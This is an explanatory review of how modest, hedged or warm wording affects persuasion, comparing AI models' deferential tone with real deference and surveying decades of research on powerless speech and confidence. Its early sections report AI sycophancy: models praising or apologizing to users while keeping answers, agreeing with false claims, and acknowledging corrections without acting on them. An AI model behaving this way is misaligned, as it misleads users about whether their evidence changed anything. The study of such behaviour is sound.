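# Deferential tone in AI models as a form of influence

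## Deferential tone, actual deference and how influence is measured

AI models often answer questions and give advice in modest language. They hedge, admit that they make mistakes, praise the user's point and say that the decision is the user's. Psychologists and linguists studied such wording in human speakers for decades before chatbots existed, and researchers now run similar experiments with AI. This work bears on whether modest wording makes a claim more persuasive and whether it shows that the model takes the user's view into account.

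A user might ask a model whether to sell a twelve-year-old car. The model recommends selling because repairs on a car that old tend to get expensive, but adds that it could be wrong and that the choice is the user's. The user replies that a mechanic inspected the car last week and expects no more than $300 of work this year. The model calls this a very good point, repeats that the user knows the car best, and recommends selling. The user mentions driving only at weekends. The model thanks the user for the detail and recommends selling. After a third objection, it replies just as graciously and gives the same advice. The model has said several times that it may be mistaken, but none of the facts the user supplied has changed its recommendation.

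AI models often apologize to a user who disagrees with them but keep their original claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies models' replies to such disagreement. On average, 85% of the replies validated the user and 32.7% contained an explicit apology. The original claim was kept in 58.7% of the replies with an apology, compared with 68.1% of those without one. Apologies also became more frequent as users pushed harder, from 22.5% under mild challenges to 42.4% under strong ones. Some of the claims the models kept were presumably correct, and models should keep correct claims, but users could infer very little from an apology about whether the answer had changed.

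### Tone and substance

Deferential tone, or stylistic deference, is wording that sounds modest or yielding, whatever the speaker then does. It has four parts:

- Hedges are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "perhaps", "I think" or "it may be".
- Admissions of limits concern the speaker more than the claim: "I can get this sort of thing wrong", "I haven't seen the car".
- Warmth is wording that conveys friendliness, care or empathy, including praise.
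- Polite wording softens the act of advising, as in "you might want to consider" or "of course, it's up to you".

The parts of a deferential tone overlap in practice ("I'm not sure I agree" is both hedged and polite), but experimenters usually vary one at a time, and there is no reason to expect the same result from each.

*Appeasing Equals* (Fragale, Sumanth and colleagues, 2012) defines verbal deference as language that conveys a willingness to yield to another person's preferences or opinions as a sign of respect, which makes it largely a matter of appearance. The paper treats such language as a form of influence whether or not the speaker intends it, because it changes how the recipient sees the speaker. This definition suits AI models because researchers can measure how a model's wording affects readers without first settling what the model intends. But the influence it describes is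 narrow. The recipient comes to see the sender as yielding and unthreatening, but may not accept what the sender claims. In a study of a year of e-mails from a division of the energy company Enron, and in a second study of management professionals, people used the most deferential wording with colleagues of similar rank. It came most often from people anxious to keep their own status.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people hedge when they are unsure, but also to be polite, to address someone of higher status, or to limit the blame if they turn out wrong. Hedging words are also imprecise. In the studies reviewed, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%. The paper also examines five commercial AI models and finds that the fit between their hedged or firm wording and the correctness of their answers ranged from perfect to inverted.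 So a hedge doesn't guarantee calibration, which is the match between how sure a source sounds and how often it is right.

Substantive deference means giving real weight to the other person's evidence and judgement, and leaving their decisions to them. A model gives weight to a user's evidence when relevant facts change its answer, or its confidence in the answer, by roughly as much as they should. It leaves the decision to the user when it supplies what the user needs to choose and then goes along with the choice. A model can do either without the other. It might remain convinced that the user should sell the car, but help book the repair without further argument. Or it might accept the mechanic's figure, conclude that the user should keep the car, and take down the advertisement without asking.

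Giving weight is different from giving in. If the user objects only that the car feels fine, the new evidence is thin and the advice may rightly stand. A model that drops a correct answer under pressure shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user against the evidence. (Telling these cases apart takes tests of the model's behaviour, which come later.)

Tone and substance vary independently, so the same advice about the car can take four forms once the user has mentioned the mechanic:

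| | Yielding | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential | "I may have misjudged this, and you know the car far better than I do. With only $300 of work ahead, keeping it looks cheaper. It's your call either way." | "That's such a helpful detail, and I could easily be wrong. It's your call, of course. I'd still gently lean towards selling." |
| Blunt | "My repair estimate was too high. At $300, keeping it is cheaper. Tell me which you want and I'll do the paperwork." | "No. Cars that age get expensive. Sell it." |

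Of the two mixed replies, the gracious one ignores the mechanic's figure and the curt one acts on it.

Both mixtures appear in measurements of real models. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledge a user's correction with how often they revise their work. In coding tasks, models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and acted on 86.4%, so they acknowledged at least 7% without acting on them. In writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and acted on 94.3%, so they acted on at least 10% without acknowledging them.

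Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for a similar split inside the models. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions in which the user also asserted an answer, sometimes a false one, and recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes on the way to its next word. For each behaviour, such as praising the user or agreeing with a false claim, they calculated a direction:

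*w* = (average activation when the behaviour is present) − (average activation when it is absent)

Adding a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model runs strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. When the researchers added the praise direction, the models praised more but agreed with false claims about as often as before. Adding the direction for false agreement left praise largely unchanged. These results cover only a small part of the distinction between deferential tone and actual deference, because praise is only one kind of warmth and agreeing with falsehoods is a fault, not a form of substantive deference. Even so, a developer who removes the flattery may leave the false agreement in place.

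Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested a version of the four-way design on people. Their 224 American participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and it either moved to the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale. The effect of tone on these ratings depended on whether the chatbot adapted its position. The complimentary chatbot scored 4.03 when it stayed balanced and 3.55 when it adapted, while the neutral chatbot scored 3.71 when it stayed balanced and 4.09 when it adapted.

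The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of deference. The adapting chatbot dropped whichever side of the argument the participant disliked, which is closer to sycophancy than to weighing evidence. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81.

### How wording could change a listener's mind

A deferential tone could affect persuasion in at least four ways, not all in the same direction. Listeners may hear hedging as a lack of confidence and conclude that the claim is weaker. They may also see a speaker who volunteers a weakness as honest and well-meaning, because that speaker seems to have less to hide. The tone could change how closely listeners examine the argument. It could also lower resistance, if people who feel free to refuse have less urge to push back (psychologists call that urge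 reactance, and it has its own section).

The confidence route has the most direct experimental support. The confidence heuristic is the tendency to take a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign of being right. According to Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, knowing the right answer makes people confident, and sounding confident helps them persuade others. When confidence does come from knowledge, listeners do well to follow it. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found that people also follow misplaced confidence. They asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

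Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, worked out when the preference gives way. Their participants guessed people's weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise. Some advisers expressed about 95% confidence and others about 30%, and the experimenters set accuracy separately. To measure influence they divided how far the participant moved by how far the participant could have moved:

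weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |adviser's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.75. When participants never learned the true weights, the weight of advice was 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for unconfident ones, and accuracy made no difference. When participants learned the answer after each photograph, it was 0.82 for accurate advisers and 0.53 for inaccurate ones, and confidence no longer had a reliable effect. In a further condition, participants could pay to learn how accurate the adviser was, and 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

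This suggests that an AI model that hedges will have less influence when users cannot check its answer, and that users will check more often when they can. However, the advisers in this experiment expressed confidence as a percentage, and phrases like "perhaps" and "I think" may not have the same effect.

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in 1981, explains why the other routes are harder to predict. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who have the motivation and ability to think carefully judge the arguments on their merits, which the theory calls the central route. People who lack either one take the peripheral route, where they rely on simple cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Opinions formed this way tend to fade sooner and change more easily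 in response to counterarguments.

Petty and Briñol (2008) write in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that the same feature of a message can affect persuasion in several ways. It can serve as a cue when people are thinking little. It can also change how much they think, bias their thoughts for or against the message, or alter how much they trust those thoughts. To test whether a feature makes people think more, researchers give some participants strong arguments and others weak ones. The strength of the arguments greatly affects how careful readers react but makes little difference to inattentive readers. Using this method, Priester and Petty (1995) found that people examine a message more closely when they doubt that its source is trustworthy.

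The finding suggests that a deferential tone could have opposite effects. If "I could be wrong" makes a model seem unreliable, users should read its argument more carefully, which helps a good argument and hurts a bad one. If the same words make the model seem honest, users may read less carefully and accept a bad argument. An experiment that used only strong arguments, or averaged over strong and weak ones, could miss both effects. The placement of a disclaimer might also matter, since Petty and Briñol report that information about a source's credibility biases people's thoughts when it comes before the message and changes their confidence in those thoughts when it comes after. The theory does not predict that deferential wording is persuasive in general.

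### Trust, reliance and belief change

Writers on AI often use "trust" for anything from liking a chatbot to obeying it. Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, the belief that a source is competent, honest and well meaning. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on what the source says. Belief change is a shift in what a person thinks is true or how sure they are of it. A hurried user may rely on an answer without believing it, and a sceptic may be convinced by an argument from a source they don't trust.

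Records of real conversations capture only part of this. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified users' next messages in several hundred thousand chatbot exchanges as accepting, checking or challenging. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their messages checked or challenged it. "Accepting" meant carrying on without visible protest, and the researchers note that the transcripts mostly don't show private beliefs or later decisions. Users both checked and challenged answers more often when the model expressed uncertainty, which fits the idea that hedges invite scrutiny, although these are correlations.

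Experiments can do better, and two measures matter most for judging a deferential tone. The effect of tone is a difference between two shifts in belief:

effect of tone = (belief shift under deferential wording) − (belief shift under plain wording)

The deferential and plain versions of a message must make the same claim with the same supporting argument, and a shift counts as positive when it goes towards the claim. Suppose that agreement with a claim rises from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale after the deferential version and from 40 to 55 after the plain one. The deferential message persuaded people, but its tone had an effect of −3 points. The sign of a shift matters, but weight of advice drops it, so someone who moves 10 pounds away from the adviser's estimate gets the same score as someone who moves 10 pounds towards it.

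Greater influence is welcome when the model is right and harmful when it is wrong, so a second measure has to take account of accuracy:

discrimination = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If a warmer tone raises acceptance of right answers from 70% to 80% and of wrong answers from 40% to 50%, discrimination (the gap between the two rates) stays at 30 points. Users rely on the model more but are no better at telling when they should.

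Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of AI advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested its influence. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed advisers with a perfect record 67% of the time and advisers who had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of adviser were equally persuasive. People kept taking advice from advisers that had misled them every time because nothing in the conversations showed that the advice was wrong.

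Many studies of tone ask participants only how much they trust the model. But people can rate a source as more trustworthy without believing its claims more, and they may even believe them less. In the two weight-guessing studies by Sah and colleagues, ratings of an adviser's credibility correlated with the adviser's influence at only 0.44 and 0.20, so the ratings accounted for about 19% and 4% of the variation in influence. In the first study, participants rated the credibility of confident but inaccurate advisers well below that of modest inaccurate ones (2.23 against 2.84), yet confidence had no reliable effect on how far participants moved their estimates.

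The gap can also be wide in everyday use. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. Sun and Wang found the opposite pattern. The chatbot's manner and stance affected participants' trust, but their opinions of self-driving cars showed no significant overall change. The lack of change is weaker evidence about persuasion than it looks, because half of the chatbots agreed with what the participant already thought.

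## Why powerless speech usually persuades less

Most experiments on modest wording have used what researchers call powerless speech, which has many hedges, hesitations, tag questions (such as "isn't it?" at the end of a statement) and very polite forms. People who talk this way usually seem less competent and persuade less. But experimenters have mostly tested these features together, and AI models share only some of them. Experiments on hedges alone have had mixed results, and the choice of hedge seems to matter a good deal.

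### From "women's language" to the courtroom

The linguist Robin Lakoff started this line of research with *Language and Woman's Place* (1975). Lakoff argued that women learned to speak in ways associated with low social power. These included hedges, tag questions, very polite forms, intensifiers such as "really", adjectives such as "adorable", and an unusually large vocabulary for colours. Lakoff relied mainly on introspection and casual observation, and researchers who later counted tentative wording found only a small difference between women and men.

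According to Oba and Berger's *How Hedges Impact Persuasion* (2022), the anthropologist William O'Barr looked for similar features in more than 150 hours of court testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses hedged and hesitated more than judges and expert witnesses did. In *Linguistic Evidence* (1982), O'Barr connected this style with social status rather than gender and called it powerless. "Powerful" speech in this research just means speech without these markers, such as "The van was blue" instead of "I guess the van was, um, kind of blue."

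Experimenters compare powerless speech with plain statements rather than emphatic claims of certainty, and plain statements are already persuasive. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) ran nine studies with 2,784 participants and found that people often trust a statement less when the speaker calls it certain. In their pilot study, participants imagined two men in a pub giving driving distances. One simply gave a figure, and the other said he was certain of his. Of the participants, 58% thought the first man was more confident. Teigen and Juanchich point out that nobody says "I am certain it is raining" unless someone might disagree.

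It is well established that powerless speech makes people think less of the speaker. In 1978, Bonnie Erickson, Allan Lind, Bruce Johnson and O'Barr followed up the courtroom work with a laboratory experiment. They presented a witness's testimony in either a powerful or a powerless style, and participants found the powerless witness less credible. *Style Versus Substance* (Sparks and Areni, 2008) reports that other researchers have since found that powerless speakers also seem less intelligent, competent and attractive.

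Early descriptions of powerless speech included polite forms such as "sir", intensifiers, and vague pointing phrases such as "that one there". In 1984 James Bradac and Anthony Mulac identified tag questions, hedges and hesitations as the strongest signs of powerlessness. Later experimenters mostly used those markers and largely left out polite wording, so the research offers little guidance on phrases like "you might want to consider".

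### Effects on agreement

A speaker who seems less credible is not necessarily less persuasive. Pamela Gibbons, Jon Busch and James Bradac reported in 1991 that powerless speech hurt participants' impressions of the speaker but had no effect on how much they changed their opinions.

The written format of many early experiments might explain such results. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* (Sparks, Areni and Cox, 1998) presented a message as text, audio or video. Powerless wording made the message less persuasive to people who heard or watched it, but not to people who read it. Readers can slow down and reread, which makes the arguments easier to judge, while listeners have to keep up and seem to rely more on their impression of the speaker.

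*Language power and persuasion* (Areni and Sparks, 2005) found that powerful language was more persuasive both in print and on video when a speaker recommended a new electronics product. This contradicts the earlier pattern, in which powerless language mattered less in text. Hedging may therefore make chatbots less persuasive even though they mostly reply in text.

Careful listening doesn't reliably remove the effect either. Holtgraves and Lasky (1999), in *Linguistic power and persuasion*, played people a persuasive message with or without frequent hedges, hesitations and tag questions, and varied how well they could concentrate on it. People who heard the powerless version thought less of the speaker and the arguments, and favoured the proposal less, whether or not they could think about the message in depth.

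Other researchers have found much weaker effects. In *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002) asked 115 students to read a speech in favour of raising a university's parking fees by $100 a year. The powerless version, about 320 words long, had 15 or 16 hedges, hesitations and tag questions. Readers thought its speaker had less self-control and less control over others, but in their main analysis the researchers found no effect on support for the increase. Stronger arguments did raise support, from 3.36 to 4.43 on a seven-point scale.

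Hosman and colleagues then traced the links between style, readers' thoughts and their opinions. This time they found a small direct effect in favour of powerful speech (0.25 in standardized units, against 0.31 for argument strength). An indirect effect partly cancelled it. Powerful speech led to more favourable thoughts about the speaker's personal qualities, and readers who had those thoughts supported the increase less. The researchers suggest that readers may have worried that an impressive speaker might well get the fee approved.

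A 1998 meta-analysis by Nancy Burrell and Randal Koper statistically pooled the results of early experiments and found that powerless language tends to reduce persuasion. It included fewer than ten comparisons, and most of the experiments described here came later. Powerless language probably reduces persuasion on average, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The scanner experiment

In a 2008 experiment, Sparks and Areni varied the style, the quality of the arguments and the reading time, and also recorded what readers were thinking. The participants were 118 business students, who read what they believed was a word-for-word transcript of a customer praising a fictional computer scanner, the Scann-X. The transcript was just under 600 words long before the researchers added any markers. Some students had five minutes to read it and others had 20 seconds.

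In the version with strong arguments, the scanner took 5 to 10 seconds to scan a colour document, cost less than $200 and had a five-year warranty. In the weak version it took 5 to 10 minutes, cost $300 and had a 30-day warranty. The powerless transcripts contained 48 markers, or about one for every twelve words of the original text:

- 12 hedges, such as "I guess" and "I think"
- 6 tag questions, such as "isn't it?"
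- 18 verbal hesitations, such as "you know"
- 12 nonverbal hesitations, such as "um"

Students then rated the purchase of the scanner on six seven-point scales, which the researchers averaged. The mean rating was 3.74 with powerless language and 4.50 with powerful language. Powerless language scored lower in all four combinations of reading time and argument quality:

| Reading time | Arguments | Powerful | Powerless | Difference |
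|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Strong | 5.68 | 4.42 | −1.26 |
| 5 minutes | Weak | 3.70 | 3.04 | −0.66 |
| 20 seconds | Strong | 5.13 | 4.05 | −1.08 |
| 20 seconds | Weak | 3.63 | 3.44 | −0.19 |

The powerless style seems to have lowered ratings of the scanner more when the arguments were strong than when they were weak, possibly because ratings of a scanner backed by weak arguments had less room to fall. Among students who had five minutes to read, this difference was not statistically significant. These students still rated the scanner lower when the customer hedged and hesitated, even though they answered 3.4 of five questions about the content correctly, compared with 1.1 for those who had 20 seconds.

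Substance seems to have mattered more than style in Sparks and Areni's study, although they conclude that style appears to be more important. Strong arguments raised average scores by about 1.4 points over weak ones, while powerful language raised them by about 0.8 points over powerless language. At both reading times, students preferred a good scanner described by a hesitant customer to a bad scanner described by a fluent one.

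The students also listed the thoughts they had while reading, and two coders sorted these by whether they were about the arguments or the speaker. Among students with five minutes, powerless language cut the average number of thoughts about the arguments from 3.5 to 1.4 and raised the number about the speaker from 0.7 to 2.9. The total hardly changed, at a little over four thoughts per student, so the markers shifted readers' thoughts from the scanner to the person describing it without making them think less.

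This shift made readers give strong arguments less credit and find less fault with weak ones. The researchers subtracted each student's unfavourable thoughts about the arguments from the favourable ones. Among students given five minutes to read, the average was 1.20 for strong arguments and −3.07 for weak ones when the language was powerful, and 0.13 and −1.21 when it was powerless. The gap between strong and weak arguments therefore fell from more than four thoughts to about 1.3. But powerless language did not help the scanner described with weak arguments overall. Readers also thought worse of the speaker, so their final rating of that scanner was lower than it was without powerless language.

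In Petty and Briñol's account of persuasion, doubts about a source can make people examine its arguments more closely. In the scanner experiment, signs of doubt had nearly the opposite effect, possibly because the students had to deal with them while reading the arguments. A warning about a speaker's honesty can come before the message and leave it easy to follow, whereas an "um" in the middle of a sentence interrupts it.

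Readers' thoughts about the speaker could also account statistically for much of the lower ratings. When Sparks and Areni adjusted for how favourable those thoughts were, the effect of style shrank and was no longer statistically significant at either reading time. This is consistent with readers noticing the markers, deciding that the speaker is unsure or inept, and rating the product lower as a result. However, the students wrote down their thoughts after reading, and some may have criticized the speaker because they already disliked the scanner. Sparks and Areni had also asked the students to judge whether the testimonial was suitable for an advertisement, and they acknowledge that this practically told the students to think about the speaker.

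### Why this says little about AI models

Thirty of the 48 markers in the scanner testimonial were hesitations, such as "um" or "you know". AI models rarely write these, so their answers lack most of what made the testimonial powerless. Only a quarter of the markers were hedges, and the experiment had no version with hedges alone, so their share of the drop from 4.50 to 3.74 is unknown. Sparks and Areni suggest that students may have needed to see only a few "ums" to decide that the speaker lacked confidence.

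The setting was also unusual. People say "um" without meaning to and expect an editor to remove it from print, so a transcript that keeps every hesitation makes its speaker look unprepared, especially in a draft advertisement. A hedge in a written answer looks deliberate, and readers may take "this will probably work" as a considered judgement about the chances rather than a lack of fluency. Even a cautious model seldom hedges every dozen words. Spoken AI systems that imitate human hesitations would match the experiment more closely.

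### Hedges on their own

Hedges affect impressions even without hesitations. Hosman (1989), in *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifiers*, varied the three features separately in two studies and compared each combination with a fully powerless message, which also contained polite forms and fillers such as "oh, well". Hedges and hesitations each changed how authoritative and how sociable the speaker seemed. People rated a message significantly differently from the fully powerless one only if it had few hedges and few hesitations.

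The evidence on listeners' opinions is less consistent. In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, Smith, Siltanen and Hosman (1998) varied hedges and hesitations separately for speakers with three levels of expertise. The effect of hedges on how authoritative speakers seemed depended on their expertise. The effect on opinions came from hesitations, which made highly expert speakers less persuasive but made no difference for the others.

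Kevin Blankenship and Thomas Holtgraves examined the markers of powerless speech separately in *The Role of Different Markers of Linguistic Powerlessness in Persuasion* (2005). A message with six hedges was less persuasive than one with none. In *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion* (2011), Hosman and Siltanen tested hedges and tag questions together with argument quality. Tag questions changed how people saw the speaker and the message, and indirectly affected their opinions. Hedges had no reported effect on persuasion.

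A hedge can make speech less persuasive by weakening the claim itself. "Um, the fee would pay for repairs" makes the same claim as the sentence without "um", but "the fee might pay for repairs" makes a weaker one. Experimenters can easily change content along with style, as in the parking-fee speech by Hosman and colleagues. A professor reported a link between fees and the condition of parking facilities "in virtually every case" in the powerful version, but "in some cases" in the powerless one. A reader who found the powerless version less convincing could have been responding to the weaker evidence.

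The philosopher Stephen Toulmin included hedges such as "possibly" in his model of argument as qualifiers, which indicate how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. On that view, people who become less convinced when they hear "possibly" have understood the speaker correctly. The hedge is a fault only if it makes the claim sound weaker than the evidence warrants. Most of these experiments cannot show whether it does, because they use invented products and proposals and do not independently measure how confident the speaker should be.

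### Which hedges cost least

Oba and Berger argue that the results conflict because researchers have treated all hedges as alike. One earlier experiment used "probably" and "possibly" in the same message, although "probably" implies a much higher likelihood. Oba and Berger sort hedges by how likely they make the claim sound and by whether the speaker takes ownership of them with "I", "me" or "my". "It looks like the battery" and "It looks to me like the battery" express a similar degree of doubt, but only the second explicitly marks the opinion as the speaker's.

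Researchers first collected 26 hedges and put each into the same sentence about a barbecue grill. People rated the grill more highly when the hedge suggested a high likelihood and when it was personal. But the same 15 people rated all 26 versions, which must have made the differences in wording easy to notice.

A pair of later experiments hid the comparison and asked people to make a real choice. In each, 111 participants chose which of two articles to read. The first article took longer and brought no extra pay, but a comment from an earlier reader recommended it. Participants saw only one version of the comment:

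| Experiment | Wording of the comment | Chose the longer article |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| Likelihood | "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| Likelihood | "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Perspective | "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| Perspective | "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| Perspective | "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

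Adding "I guess" to the recommendation reduced the number of people who took it by about two-thirds, while "I believe" caused no measurable drop. The evidence that bad hedges hurt is stronger than the evidence that good ones are harmless, because with about 37 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a drop of 15 or 20 percentage points from "I believe" or "looks to me like". The advantage of the personal version over the general one (63% against 44%) was also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

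A larger experiment with 400 participants supports both distinctions more firmly. Each person imagined shopping for a product such as a blender and read one hedged opinion that it would be excellent. On a seven-point scale that combined how good the product seemed with how likely they were to buy it, average scores rose from 4.00 for "It feels like" to 4.56 for "It feels to me like", 4.73 for "Arguably" and 5.09 for "I'd argue". These phrases may differ in more than likelihood, since "I'd argue" suggests that the speaker has reasons and "it feels like" suggests a hunch. The experiment also had no plain version, so it ranks the hedges but doesn't show how any of them compares with an unhedged opinion.

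Oba and Berger attribute both effects to how confident the speaker seems. People who used "I'd argue" and other personal or high-likelihood hedges seemed more confident, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the type of hedge had no further significant effect on persuasion. This fits the confidence heuristic, with confidence expressed through a hedge instead of a percentage. Teigen and Juanchich cite a successful 2024 replication of the heuristic by Løhre and colleagues. In two further experiments by Oba and Berger, the choice of hedge mattered less when the speaker knew little about cars or had just started waiting tables.

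Oba, Berger and Boghrati later published an expanded version of this work, which added an analysis of millions of online reviews and reached the same conclusions about likelihood and personal perspective. They also report that hedging can protect a speaker from backlash without making the recommendation less persuasive. *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*, a summary of the published research by the business school site Knowledge at Wharton, says that personal hedges helped less when the speaker was a brand rather than a person. This leaves some doubt about how much they help AI models, which say "I" but also speak for a company, so experiments with the models themselves are a better guide.

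The preference for personal wording has limits among human speakers too. Teigen and Juanchich found that people considered "it is certain" more accurate than "I am certain", which seems to be the reverse of what Oba and Berger found. Both could be right. "I am certain" reminds the listener that the claim rests on someone's judgement, whereas "it is certain" suggests outside evidence. A weak phrase like "it looks like" suggests little evidence to begin with, and adding "to me" at least shows that someone vouches for the claim. The speaker's expertise may also matter. In earlier work by Juanchich and colleagues (2017), people gave more weight to personal certainty mainly when it came from experts, and found non-experts more trustworthy when they used the impersonal form.

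None of these experiments tested whether people who say "I believe" are more confident, or more often right, than people who say "it looks like". Oba and Berger leave open whether people who use personal hedges are more confident or only sound more confident. If they only sound more confident, a writer could replace "it looks like" with "it looks to me like" and gain influence without better evidence, while seeming just as modest.

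## When tentative speakers gain influence

Tentative speech usually costs a speaker some influence, but several experiments have found that it can add influence. The speakers who benefited were a dean, an expert, women addressing men, and teammates, and in each case the benefit depended on who was speaking or what the listener needed. Most of these results look weaker on inspection. A large replication contradicted the finding about experts, later experiments on women found nearly the opposite, and the finding about teammates was about status rather than persuasion. The result for the dean is more interesting because the tentative wording made readers more critical, so it helped only good arguments.

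### Tag questions from a dean

A tag question can press the listener to agree rather than express doubt, as when a lawyer says to a witness, "You were at the house that night, weren't you?" In a 1984 study of court recordings, Sandra Harris found that judges, clerks and lawyers used tag questions more than defendants did, although early research on powerless speech had treated such questions as a sign of low power.

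Blankenship and Craig (2007), in *Language and persuasion*, tested whether the effect of tag questions depends on who asks them. They gave 154 psychology students an editorial arguing that university seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half the students believed that the university's dean had written it, and the other half believed that a local high-school student had. The editorial made either strong or weak arguments, and it contained either five tag questions, such as "isn't it?" and "don't you think?", or none. Readers then gave their opinion of the proposal on nine-point scales. When they thought the dean was the author, their average ratings were:

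| Dean's editorial | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag questions | 4.62 | 4.43 | 0.19 |
| Five tag questions | 5.87 | 3.68 | 2.19 |

Without tag questions, readers hardly distinguished between strong and weak arguments from the dean. Adding tag questions raised support by 1.25 points when the arguments were strong and lowered it by 0.75 points when they were weak. By the test Petty and Briñol describe, a wider gap means more careful reading. The thoughts readers listed afterwards fit this explanation, since they predicted opinions of the dean's proposal only when the editorial contained tag questions.

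The dean's tag questions made no reliable difference on average across strong and weak arguments (4.78 with them, 4.53 without), so an experiment that did not separate the two kinds of argument would have found no reliable effect.

Blankenship and Craig suggest that readers assume a dean knows the subject, so they take a tag question such as "isn't it?" as a confident challenge to find something wrong, and they have to check the argument to answer it. The same words sound like self-doubt when they come from a high-school student. The student's tag questions lowered average agreement from 5.46 to 4.48, with no sign that the drop depended on the quality of the arguments.

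The comparison between the dean and the student is imperfect. Readers gave the dean, who was meant to be the credible source, only 4.44 out of 9 for credibility, against 3.78 for the student. Without tag questions, the student was more persuasive than the dean. Blankenship and Craig think that readers paid more attention to the student from the start because it was odd for a teenager to call for an exam they might later have to take. In a follow-up with 65 people, participants did find the student a more surprising advocate than the dean.

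The two authors therefore differed in how surprising they were as well as how credible. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked only at people who had read the version of the dean's editorial that used tag questions. Argument strength seemed to matter more to those who found the dean credible, but the pattern was statistically significant only after they added data from an earlier experiment.

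Even if the result holds, it is odd evidence for the influence of deferential language, since the researchers themselves say the dean's tag questions worked because readers did not see them as deferential.

### Experts who sound unsure

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, argued that experts persuade more when they express uncertainty, while non-experts persuade more when they express certainty. They proposed that a mismatch between speakers' expertise and how sure they sound attracts interest, which can make their message more influential. Three experiments supported this claim, including one in which people read a restaurant recommendation.

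This incongruity hypothesis conflicts with the confidence heuristic, which implies that sounding sure should help experts and non-experts alike. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) tested the two against each other by repeating the restaurant experiment with 1,018 participants. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data.

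They measured the effect of certainty as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average persuasion when certain − average persuasion when uncertain) ÷ standard deviation

A positive *d* means that certainty helped.

| Source of the recommendation | Effect of certainty (*d*) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.52 |
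| Non-expert | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.36 |

The figure for experts was positive, but it should have been negative if Karmarkar and Tormala were right. If anything, certainty helped experts more than non-experts, although the difference was negligible by the researchers' main test. The effect for experts was small, with a *d* of 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen reader of the confident expert would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the unsure one about 58% of the time.

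Doubt may hurt an expert less when there is a good reason for it. Løhre and colleagues added a test that controlled for the reason the reviewer gave for being sure or unsure. Certainty still helped (*d* = 0.25), and the type of reason did not change the effect as they had predicted.

The replication covers only one of the three original experiments, so the claim about unsure experts might still hold in some other setting. But the 2010 paper doesn't give experts who want to be believed a good reason to add doubt. The earlier experiment by Smith, Siltanen and Hosman supports this conclusion, because hesitations hurt only the most expert speakers.

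The idea may hold in a narrower form. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The preference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. This makes sense if reflective people consider how much anyone could know. To them, an adviser who is nearly sure where share prices will be next year would seem not to understand share prices, but anyone can be sure that the sun will rise tomorrow. However, the finding concerns perceived expertise, and the preferred advisers were still fairly confident.

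### Status and gender

People who know a lot don't always have high status. A junior employee may be the only person in a meeting who understands the software, and colleagues may resent hearing about it in a commanding tone. Loyd, Whitson and Thomas-Hunt (2010), in *Expertise in your midst*, studied high-status and low-status experts who shared what they knew in either a powerful or a powerless style. High-status experts had more influence when they used powerful speech, and low-status experts when they used powerless speech. People also liked the experts better when style and status matched, which seemed to account for the difference in influence.

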